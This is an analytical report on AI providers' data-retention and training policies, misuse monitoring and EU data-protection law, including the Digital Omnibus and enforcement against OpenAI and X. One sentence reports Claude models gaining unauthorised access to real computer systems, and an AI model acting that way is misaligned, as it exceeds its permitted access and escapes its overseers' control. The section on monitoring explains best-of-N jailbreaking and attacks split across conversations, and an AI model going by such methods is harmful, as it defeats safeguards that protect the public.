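This gives Anthropic, which already gets most of its revenue from businesses, a reason to offer free access without ads. It may also encourage restraint, because an employee who distrusts Claude is unlikely to recommend it. But a free plan that attracts future customers also produces conversations that Anthropic can use for training. The New Republic's critic goes further and describes consumers as test subjects for a product whose psychological effects Anthropic admits it does not fully understand. This is the critic's interpretation, and the filing does not state such a purpose.

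### Why businesses get stronger terms

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. King and colleagues call this a "two-tiered system" in which paying customers get privacy automatically. However, people who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro still get consumer terms.

Businesses have their own duties to protect clients' and patients' information, and many would lose valuable secrets if a model revealed their documents or code. They have lawyers who read the terms, and one contract can be worth millions of dollars. Under the GDPR, the AI company is usually only a processor of a business customer's data.

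Business customers showed their bargaining power in September 2026, when Anthropic dropped a requirement to store data from their use of its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), Anthropic had consulted more than 100 businesses, many of which found the rule difficult to accept, and Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the models. OpenAI had announced a similar privacy option a month earlier, so competition probably contributed to the decision. Consumers who objected to Anthropic's 2025 terms had no comparable influence.

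The difference between consumer and business terms also helps sell business accounts. If an employee pastes a client's contract into a personal Claude account, consumer terms apply, and Anthropic may train on the contract if the employee has left the training setting on. The employer can avoid this by banning Claude or buying the business version.

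## When does deleting user data conflict with monitoring for misuse?

Deletion hinders monitoring when an attack is visible only across several conversations, or when nobody notices it until the records are gone. Under zero data retention, a provider can still check each prompt and answer as it passes through, but it cannot compare today's prompt with last week's.

### What a safety team loses without records

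In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one gets past the model's safeguards. If each version independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 78%. A single version may look only mildly suspicious, but 300 from one account are hard to mistake for ordinary use. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists this technique, state espionage and data extortion as reasons for storing prompts.

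Attackers can also split a task into harmless-looking parts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or which security tools could detect it in another. A security engineer might have good reason to ask either question.

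Stolen accounts pose a similar problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse involved credentials taken from business customers. If a law firm's account suddenly starts scanning other companies' networks, the change is obvious only to someone who knows what the account did before.

Without a record of what a model did, a company may also be unable to tell how an incident began or whether the same thing happened elsewhere. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a month later it was still analysing them.

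### Why customers and privacy law favour deletion

Two GDPR principles limit the logs that companies keep to detect attacks. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for stated purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Storage limitation lets the company keep the data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. Neither principle forbids these logs, and the GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data secure. But a company must be able to justify how long it keeps the logs, and it cannot assume that it may also use them for training.

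When a business customer such as a bank sends Anthropic its clients' data, Anthropic normally handles that data only as the bank's processor. If Anthropic stores the prompts for its own safety purposes, it may become a controller for that storage and need its own lawful basis. The bank would have to explain this to its clients.

Many businesses also have professional rules about who may see privileged legal material, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that customers accepted the need for review but objected to Anthropic's staff doing it. If Anthropic had stored their data, they would also have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts.

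### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses that used Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is available to the general public. The rule overrode zero data retention even for customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

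By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the records, and only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged content. Each access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter. A customer could also turn storage on for one workspace and keep zero data retention in its others, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains.

Many businesses nevertheless declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions.

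In its August risk report, Anthropic called the retention rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks" but warned that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. In its S-1, it told investors that zero data retention reduces how much misuse it can see, and that its stricter terms may have sent customers elsewhere. thezvi blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on both the retention rule and weaker models, so nobody outside the company can say how much business it lost because of the rule.

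Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the records to the customer's cloud account, on 1 September and released an early version on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, scans the stored data in occasional 15-minute sessions. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data.

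The 30-day requirement therefore remains, but in a different place. However, within weeks of calling storage essential, and before the replacement was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers, including some of its largest, use Fable with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exemption to customers' internal business applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Checks on individual requests continue.

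The redesign began before OpenAI announced its rival system on 19 August, so it was not a response to that system. Anthropic had spent months working on it with eight members of a US financial-security group that includes the largest banks' security chiefs.

### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI kept zero data retention for its strongest models, but only for customers it approves. For other businesses that build on its models, OpenAI stores logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's alternative to Anthropic's rule. Under this system, automated systems compare related conversations on storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of any problem.

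OpenAI's promise has exceptions. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. After giving written notice, it can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models. If it does this to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read flagged content.

Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets stricter terms for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google's most sensitive Gemini model, than for most Gemini models. Google Cloud did not yet have this category in August 2026.

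| Models | What the provider stores by default | How a business can avoid or limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | All prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Store them in its own cloud, or obtain the temporary exemption |
| OpenAI's models | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Get approval for zero data retention |
| Most Gemini models | Only prompts under investigation for suspected abuse, for up to 90 days | Sign a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which exempts it by default |
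| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and outputs may stay in the customer's environment for up to 30 days | Sign a Master Agreement, which rules out review by Google's staff by default |

Google says the Argon logs meet zero-data-retention standards for customers with a Master Agreement, although the data exists for up to 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI also use the term loosely for their new systems, which rely on records the customer keeps. A buyer therefore has to ask who stores the data. Google's customers cannot encrypt the Argon logs with their own keys, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers can hold the keys to their records.

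The terms can also depend on which company sells access to the model. Google logs all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days when customers use Claude Fable or OpenAI's Astra models through its cloud, unless the model's developer approves an exemption.

### The New York Times order

A court can override a company's deletion policy even if the company objects. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

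On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who built on OpenAI's models without zero data retention. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI did not have.

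OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. Wang refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to oppose it. In October she approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve data created after 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and preserve data from accounts that the publishers identified. The general duty had lasted about four and a half months, during which OpenAI did not permanently delete anything when users pressed "delete".

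The parties then disagreed over which conversations OpenAI should hand over. According to OpenAI, the publishers had first asked for 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, but later proposed to search these and hand over only the relevant ones. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

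OpenAI said that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. The publishers reasonably replied that they also needed to see conversations in which ChatGPT did not reproduce their articles, to judge how often it did, and that OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on what people used ChatGPT for. OpenAI's concern for privacy may have been sincere, but withholding the logs would also have helped it in court.

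The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so most of it was probably data that OpenAI had kept under its ordinary practice of storing chats until users delete them. That practice exposed far more people's chats to the lawsuit than a 30-day limit would have.

### What each compromise gives up

Short retention limits what a court or a thief can obtain, but it also helps a patient attacker. If data is deleted after 30 days, someone who waits 31 days between steps never has two steps on record at the same time. The limit still slows the attacker down, since a ten-step attack would take about nine months. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without explaining why that should be 30 days. A company that has to justify its retention period under the GDPR should be able to explain it.

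For most Gemini models, Google stores only suspicious prompts. This avoids retaining most customers' data but works poorly against attacks split across several prompts. If an attack has ten steps and each has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, Google has about a 60% chance of storing none of them and only about a 9% chance of storing the two or more it would need to see a connection.

A company could instead keep a risk score for each conversation and delete the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time. Scores could reveal the 300 attempts at a jailbreak. But without the text, the company could not search old conversations for a newly discovered kind of attack or reread them to check whether an alert was false.

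Restricting staff access protects users from curious or careless employees, but the records still exist. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and a court can demand it. Keeping safety logs out of training is consistent with the principle of purpose limitation and removes a commercial reason to store more data. But a strict ban can hinder safety work. Google's promise not to train any AI model on its logs, for example, would prevent it from using them to improve its misuse detectors.

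Storing data on the customer's side protects privacy better than these options, but it shifts much of the safety work to the customer, who has to staff the alert queue and investigate. This works well if someone has stolen the customer's credentials, because both companies want to stop the thief. But if the customer is responsible for the misuse, the provider must decide whether to cut off a paying client based on a label it cannot check. An attack spread over several customers is also harder to reconstruct when each holds only part of the evidence.

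Customers must still trust the provider's software, which has to decrypt the records to scan them. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes remote attestation, which gives a customer cryptographic evidence of which program is running on a machine. Tetali acknowledges that appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them.

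Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said by late August whether a court could order the disclosure of customer-held logs in a lawsuit against the AI company. In US civil cases, a company generally has to produce documents it controls, even if someone else stores them. An AI company that can scan the logs but not read them would have a good argument that it does not control them. The publishers' lawyers could still subpoena the customer.

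## When does European law allow personal data to be used for AI training?

European law allows a company to train AI on personal data without consent if the company has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. The outcome depends mainly on what people could expect when they shared the data and whether they can still refuse. In October 2026 EU governments backed an amendment to the GDPR that names legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for using personal data in AI. The amendment would leave most of the test unchanged but make old archives that contain sensitive data easier to use.

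### The test in the GDPR

A company needs a lawful basis for training even if it already has one for storing the same data. Consent is poorly suited to training because people can withdraw it at any time, but their data cannot easily be removed from a trained model. Users also cannot consent for other people. For example, a tenant who uploads a landlord's letter cannot consent on the landlord's behalf. A contract with the tenant covers answering the tenant's question but hardly covers training, because the company can answer without training on the letter. Most AI companies therefore rely on legitimate interest.

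The company must then meet three conditions and carries the burden of proof on each, according to European Law Blog. Its interest must be lawful, real rather than speculative, and precisely stated. "Improving our services" is probably too vague, while "reducing wrong answers about tenancy law" could qualify. France's data-protection authority has suggested that offering a conversational assistant, improving a product's performance and detecting fraud may all be legitimate interests, according to BCLP's *Analysing the CNIL's latest recommendations for AI systems* (2024). A purely commercial aim can also count, as the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors.

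The company must also need the personal data for that aim. If a million conversations with the names removed would improve the model as much as a hundred million unedited ones, it may use only the smaller set. In the tennis case, the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first.

Finally, the company must weigh its interest against the rights of the people whose data it uses. The balance depends heavily on what those people could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, what harm could result and whether any of them are children. In a 2023 judgment about Facebook, the Court doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

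A company that collected data for another purpose must usually show that training is compatible with that purpose. It has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it obtained the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards it offers. Storing a chat so that the user can reread it is only loosely linked to training a model on it. A company can avoid this problem for new chats by announcing both purposes before it collects them, but not for chats it already holds.

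People can object to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. ilsoftware.it's *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso* contrasts this with direct marketing, where an objection always succeeds. For AI training, timing also matters, because an objection made after training comes too late for that model.

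Stricter rules apply to data that reveals a person's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or trade union membership, and to genetic data and biometric data used for identification. The GDPR bans the use of such data with only ten exceptions, and legitimate interest is not one of them (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*). A company that wants to train on such data therefore needs an exception as well as a lawful basis. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and the person's own deliberate publication of the data. In the Facebook judgment, the Court also held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if the company collects all the data together and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest. Any large collection of human writing contains such items, so this is probably the most serious legal obstacle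 to training on text in bulk.

### What the data-protection authorities decided in 2024

In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* is the authorities' main joint answer. National authorities generally follow such opinions, but courts do not have to.

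The Irish authority wanted to know when a model counts as anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Hamburg's authority had argued a few months earlier that large language models do not store personal data. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data from the model or obtain it through queries is insignificant, considering all means reasonably likely to be used. If users can reliably obtain one private person's phone number from a model, it is not anonymous, even if no one else's data can be obtained. The developer has to document its tests against known attacks, and needs stronger evidence of anonymity for a model open to the public than for one that only a few employees can use.

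The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for both training and using a model, but only after a case-by-case assessment. It gave a conversational assistant and better detection of cyberattacks as examples of interests that could qualify. A company can strengthen its case when its interest is weighed against people's rights by removing identifiers, waiting between collecting data and training on it, or letting people opt out without giving a reason. These measures help only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB did not analyse two of the hardest questions: how the rules apply to sensitive data, and whether training is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for.

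The EDPB also considered a developer that trains a model unlawfully and then wants to use it:

| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the developer uses it | The authority decides case by case how far the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company must have checked, with a care that matches the risk, whether the developer trained it lawfully |
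| The developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it | The unlawful training does not affect the later use |

Under the last rule, a company could break the law during training and keep the product, though an authority can still fine it for the training. Few developers of large chatbots could prove that their models meet the standard for anonymity. In the other two situations, an authority can order the company to delete part of the dataset or, if nothing milder would work, the whole model.

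### Conversations, old posts and a friend's photographs

A company's interest in improving its model is much the same whatever data it uses, so most cases depend on the other parts of the test.

A chatbot company could probably train on adult users' ordinary conversations lawfully if it told them about the training before their first conversation, showed "yes" and "no" buttons of equal size, removed names and phone numbers, and waited 30 days so that users could change their minds. The users would know about the training, could prevent it without giving a reason and would have a current relationship with the company. A preset switch in small print, like the one Anthropic used in 2025, would weaken the company's argument.

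Even with a clear opt-out button, health data and data about third parties remain difficult. A user who describes a depression and does not click "no" has not explicitly consented to training on health data. A landlord mentioned in a letter that a tenant uploads receives neither a notice nor a button. The company can argue that its filters leave little about him in the data, but it has to make that argument separately, because the tenant's choice does not protect the landlord.

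Suppose a social network wants to train on public posts that its users, some of them children at the time, wrote fifteen years ago. The users expected other people to read the posts, and perhaps search engines to list them, but hardly anyone in 2011 expected a company to use them to build a chatbot. The network collected the posts to display them, so it must also show that training is compatible with that purpose.

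The option to refuse is also less effective here. If 100 million people wrote such posts and 40% no longer use their accounts, a notice inside the app wouldn't reach 40 million of them. Many posts also mention religion, illness or politics. The exception for data that people have deliberately made public may cover what a woman wrote about her own illness, but not what she wrote about her sister's. The network has an arguable case if it leaves out minors and abandoned accounts, contacts everyone else directly and accepts every objection. Without those steps its case is weak, though regulators and a German court have been more accommodating towards Meta's use of public posts than this analysis might suggest.

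In the third case, a user asks an AI agent to choose holiday pictures for an album, and the agent reads a photograph of a friend in a hospital bed. The GDPR exempts the user, whose activity is purely personal, but not the AI company. The company has a reasonable argument for processing ordinary photographs to complete the task, since the user has an interest in the result and the effect on the friend is small if the company deletes its copy afterwards. The hospital picture is harder to justify even at this stage, because it may reveal health data.

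Training on the photograph would almost certainly be unlawful. The friend did not publish it, may never have heard of the company and cannot refuse. The company would also have trouble showing that using the photograph is necessary, because it could license pictures from people who agreed to this use. Other people's choices offer the friend little protection. If the friend appears in the photo libraries of ten users, and each has an independent 80% chance of leaving training on, the chance that all ten turn it off is about one in ten million.

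### From Article 88c to Article 88 bis

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under its proposed Article 88c of the GDPR, processing needed to develop or operate AI "may be pursued for legitimate interests". According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, people's rights could still override those interests, and companies would still need consent wherever another law required it.

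The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's early decision to drop another part of the plan, a narrower definition of personal data. The Council kept Article 88c in its first compromise text, in February, but opposed it in the second, dated 15 April. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described that decision as final. By contrast, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the clause if lawmakers added safeguards, according to Agence Europe.

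In May the Cypriot presidency of the Council reduced the clause to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides judges but is not binding as an article is. Governments were due to agree on the package at the end of June, but eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the presidency in July and restored the clause on 3 September as Article 88 bis. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October.

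noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group, counts Germany among the supporters of that position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. The German vote was not mainly a defence of privacy, however. Germany objected chiefly to weak protection for trade secrets, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and had also resisted stricter rules on cookie banners.

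The Council's position differs from the Commission's proposal in several ways. European Law Blog analysed the 2 October draft, which Rudl says largely matches the adopted text on data protection.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as an interest | Treated as legitimate in general | Legitimate interest is available, but developing or operating AI is not enough by itself |
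| Whose interest counts | The controller's | The controller's or a third party's |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The ordinary right, which a company can override on compelling grounds |
| Sensitive data | A new exception for remnants in AI data | The same exception, with more safeguards |
| Personal data | A narrower definition | The existing definition, plus a new rule on pseudonymised data |

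### Does the Council's text favour AI companies automatically?

noyb claims that the adopted text automatically assumes an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company processes data "in the context of AI". This is wrong about the outcome of the test. The October draft refers to "a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party", so a company must still have such an interest. According to ilsoftware.it, the adopted document also specifies that AI development and operation do not in themselves amount to one. The company must examine its particular purpose, show that it needs the data and weigh the effect on people, as it must today.

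The Commission's version presumed only the first condition, that a company's interest in developing AI is legitimate. The company would still have had to meet the other two. The scholars on European Law Blog worry that a judge who starts from the view that AI development is worthwhile may give it more weight when balancing the competing interests. They think the Council has reduced this problem but not solved it, partly because the draft's most useful clarification was only in a recital.

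There is a similar dispute over the definition of personal data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's claim that tracking IDs, IP addresses and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR. But the Council kept the definition unchanged, as White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* also reports. The Council added Article 25a, which concerns data in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key linking the two.

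Under Article 25a, pseudonymised data is not personal for an independent recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. If the recipient passes it to someone who can, the GDPR applies again. The GDPR always covers a company that processes the data on behalf of whoever holds the key to identifying those people. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) traces the rule to the Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, so the article mostly writes existing case law into the GDPR.

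Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sells the records to an AI developer. If the developer has no realistic way to identify anyone, the GDPR would not cover its training on the records, although the hospital would still need a lawful basis for the sale. A social network could not avoid the GDPR by replacing its own users' names with codes, because it knows who they are. noyb has a fair point that the recipient would usually be the first to judge whether it can identify people, and would have a financial reason to decide that it cannot. Free text, such as the tenant's chat about the rent, is also hard to pseudonymise.

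### What would change for the three cases

The new exception for sensitive data would probably have more effect than Article 88 bis. Cornelißen explains that sensitive data could remain in training data only if the company had collected it incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it from appearing in answers or reaching third parties. The exception would remove much of the legal risk of training on old public posts, since a few remarks about illness would no longer endanger the whole dataset.

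The exception would help a company that wants to train on private chatbot conversations much less than a platform with a large archive. A recital in the Council's October draft excludes data "directly acquired by or provided to" an AI system during its deployment. On a natural reading, this exclusion covers both the user's account of a depression and the photograph of the friend in hospital. noyb is right that data from decades ago would become easier to use, but mainly because of this exception, not because companies would automatically win the balancing test.

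People who object to the use of their data would be worse off under the Council's text than under the Commission's. Under the Commission's text, someone could have stopped a social network from using their old post without giving a reason, whereas under the Council's the network could ask for a reason and might refuse. noyb notes that the Council's references to existing rights add nothing, because those rights apply anyway. Companies would still have some incentive to accept every objection, since the EDPB counts doing so in their favour.

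### Legal certainty and competitiveness

Supporters want the clause because an EDPB opinion gives companies limited security. A court could disagree with the opinion, and a developer might then be ordered to delete a model that cost billions. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, argues that putting legitimate interest into the GDPR would remove significant uncertainty that has held back European AI development, but warns that other parts of the package could bring some of it back. When the Council moved several reforms into recitals, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that companies would have to rely on non-binding passages and further EDPB guidance.

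The clause seems to add only modest certainty. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* suggests that removing it would have preserved the existing position. Companies can already rely on legitimate interest, and most could easily name a real one. They cannot predict how an authority will judge necessity and the balance of interests, and the Council's text leaves both to case-by-case decisions. A clause that gave much more certainty would have to decide part of that balance in advance, which is what the critics fear.

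The scholars on European Law Blog also object that the clause combines developing AI with operating it. Operation, which the draft does not define, includes the prompts people enter and the third-party data in them. Reading the friend's photograph once for an album carries very different risks from training on it. They add that Article 88 bis is written around one technology, although the GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, fears that companies could make unlawful practices such as personalised advertising lawful by using AI for them. The balancing test would make that difficult while it remains, but the clause would give companies one more argument.

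Supporters also expect the package to make European companies more competitive. Michael and Kostekoglou connect it to the Draghi Report, a 2024 study of the EU's economy by former central banker Mario Draghi that described complex digital rules as an obstacle to growth. In May 2026, sixteen industry and consumer associations urged governments not to weaken the proposal, according to Euronews' *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives all eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* (2026). noyb replies that most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to compete with American ones, so the change would mainly benefit Google, Meta and Microsoft.

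noyb's argument is persuasive for old posts, since few European companies own anything like Facebook's archive. A small developer could gain more from the Council's reference to third parties' interests, which would cover a platform that licenses its users' posts to someone else. But the developer would have to pay for the licence, and the platform would share in the benefit. The Commission did not estimate how these effects would add up. Rudl reports that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first.

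### Parliament's position

The Council's text is not yet law, so companies must still apply the existing GDPR. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate a final version with the Council and the Commission. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026, which largely preserves earlier proposals to safeguard people's rights and limit automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

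Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. A Council of the EU note records that EU leaders called in March for agreement on such simplification laws before the end of 2026, so the package will miss that target. The Paypers reports that, according to noyb, most members of the centre-right European People's Party favour looser rules, the centre-left wants to keep the present ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. If Parliament accepts Article 88 bis, opponents could still challenge it before the Court of Justice, which has struck down EU laws on privacy grounds before.

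## What has data-protection enforcement changed?

Data-protection authorities have changed how AI companies train on personal data but have rarely stopped it for good. Most interventions led to clearer notices, a way for people to refuse, or limits on which data a company could use. The main exception came in late 2026, when several companies promised Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) not to train on private messages that their AI agents can read. Authorities won nearly all these changes through requests, temporary bans and court action rather than fines.

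### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off its Italian users.

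The Garante agreed on 11 April to suspend the ban if OpenAI met several conditions, including publishing a privacy policy that explained its data processing (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI published the policy, let people refuse to have their data used for training, and added an age check. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes only because a regulator forced it to. That may overstate the ban's effect, since OpenAI had already stopped training on its business customers' data by default on 1 March and might eventually have offered consumers a choice too. But the ban best explains why OpenAI made the changes when it did.

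The fine came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante announced that OpenAI had to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to run an earlier campaign the Garante had ordered. The company called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

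The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled the entire decision on 18 March 2026. OpenAI therefore never paid the fine, but the opt-out it had introduced under the 2023 ban remained in place.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), rests only on which authority had the power to decide. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority and any national authority could act. It founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the DPC recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had begun formal proceedings, but it did not issue the fine until November 2024.

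The GDPR does not specify what happens to a pending case when a company acquires an EU base. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which the case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion applied only to continuing infringements. It had sent Ireland its file on the continuing infringements and kept the case on those it considered finished.

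The court disagreed because the opinion says only that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing infringements. It also objected that, under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to examine an infringement in detail before knowing which authority could deal with it. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland. The court made each side pay its own costs because the questions were new.

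Nobody has reported an appeal, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment. The Garante could challenge the judgment only in Italy's highest court, and the usual deadline appears to have passed in October.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the DPC to take up the question. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that the DPC has power over what OpenAI did before the company had an Irish base. If that is right, no authority can punish conduct from ChatGPT's launch that ended before the base existed.

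The same problem could arise with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer without an EU base. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it. Under the Rome ruling, DeepSeek could end all these cases by getting an EU base recognized a month before the first fine.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* presents the ruling as an example of companies exploiting the system. The timing only weakly supports this in OpenAI's case, since OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary six days before Italy's ban. But a company that now faces a national investigation has an obvious incentive to open an EU office quickly. Only a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice or a change in the law would remove that incentive.

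### X's public posts

SpaceX owns both the social network X and xAI. On 7 May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. It began offering an opt-out ten weeks later, on 16 July, according to PYMNTS's *X Stops Using Some EU User Posts for AI Training*. Kelly and O'Shea report that two consumer groups, Euroconsumers and Altroconsumo, complained to the DPC that X had explained the training poorly and collected more data than it needed.

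In August the DPC used a power reserved for urgent cases to ask Ireland's High Court to stop X from using the posts. No lead authority had done this before. X called the order "unwarranted, overbroad" and said the DPC had singled it out, but within days it agreed to suspend the practice. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the DPC closed the case, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X over its Grok AI*. X also agreed to delete the affected datasets.

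The court action best explains X's decision to stop, because talks had failed and X was still resisting the day before it agreed. The commitment covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and the published accounts mention deleting datasets but not any model X had trained on them. Because X agreed to stop, the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful.

The DPC returned to that question in April 2025, when it opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, according to its notice. Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report* lists the inquiry as ongoing, and no decision had appeared by early December 2026. In February 2026 the DPC opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images that people had made with Grok, according to IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into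 X* (2026).

### What AI agents learn about other people

In late October 2026, X began training on third-party data that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. Such data can include a friend's holiday photos and personal information the agent finds online, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, which recounts a Politico Europe interview with Dale Sunderland, a commissioner at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

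The DPC told X it had serious concerns and asked it to stop the training. In November, Sunderland said X had confirmed suspending it. This took weeks, while Italy's fine took nineteen months. But X did not comment publicly, and the DPC was still trying to establish what had happened. Nobody has said whether X deleted the data it had already gathered, or whether it had used that data in a finished model.

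Sunderland also said the DPC was talking to a second company that planned to train on data from agents. He did not name the company because it had not yet begun the training, according to The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ на данных*.

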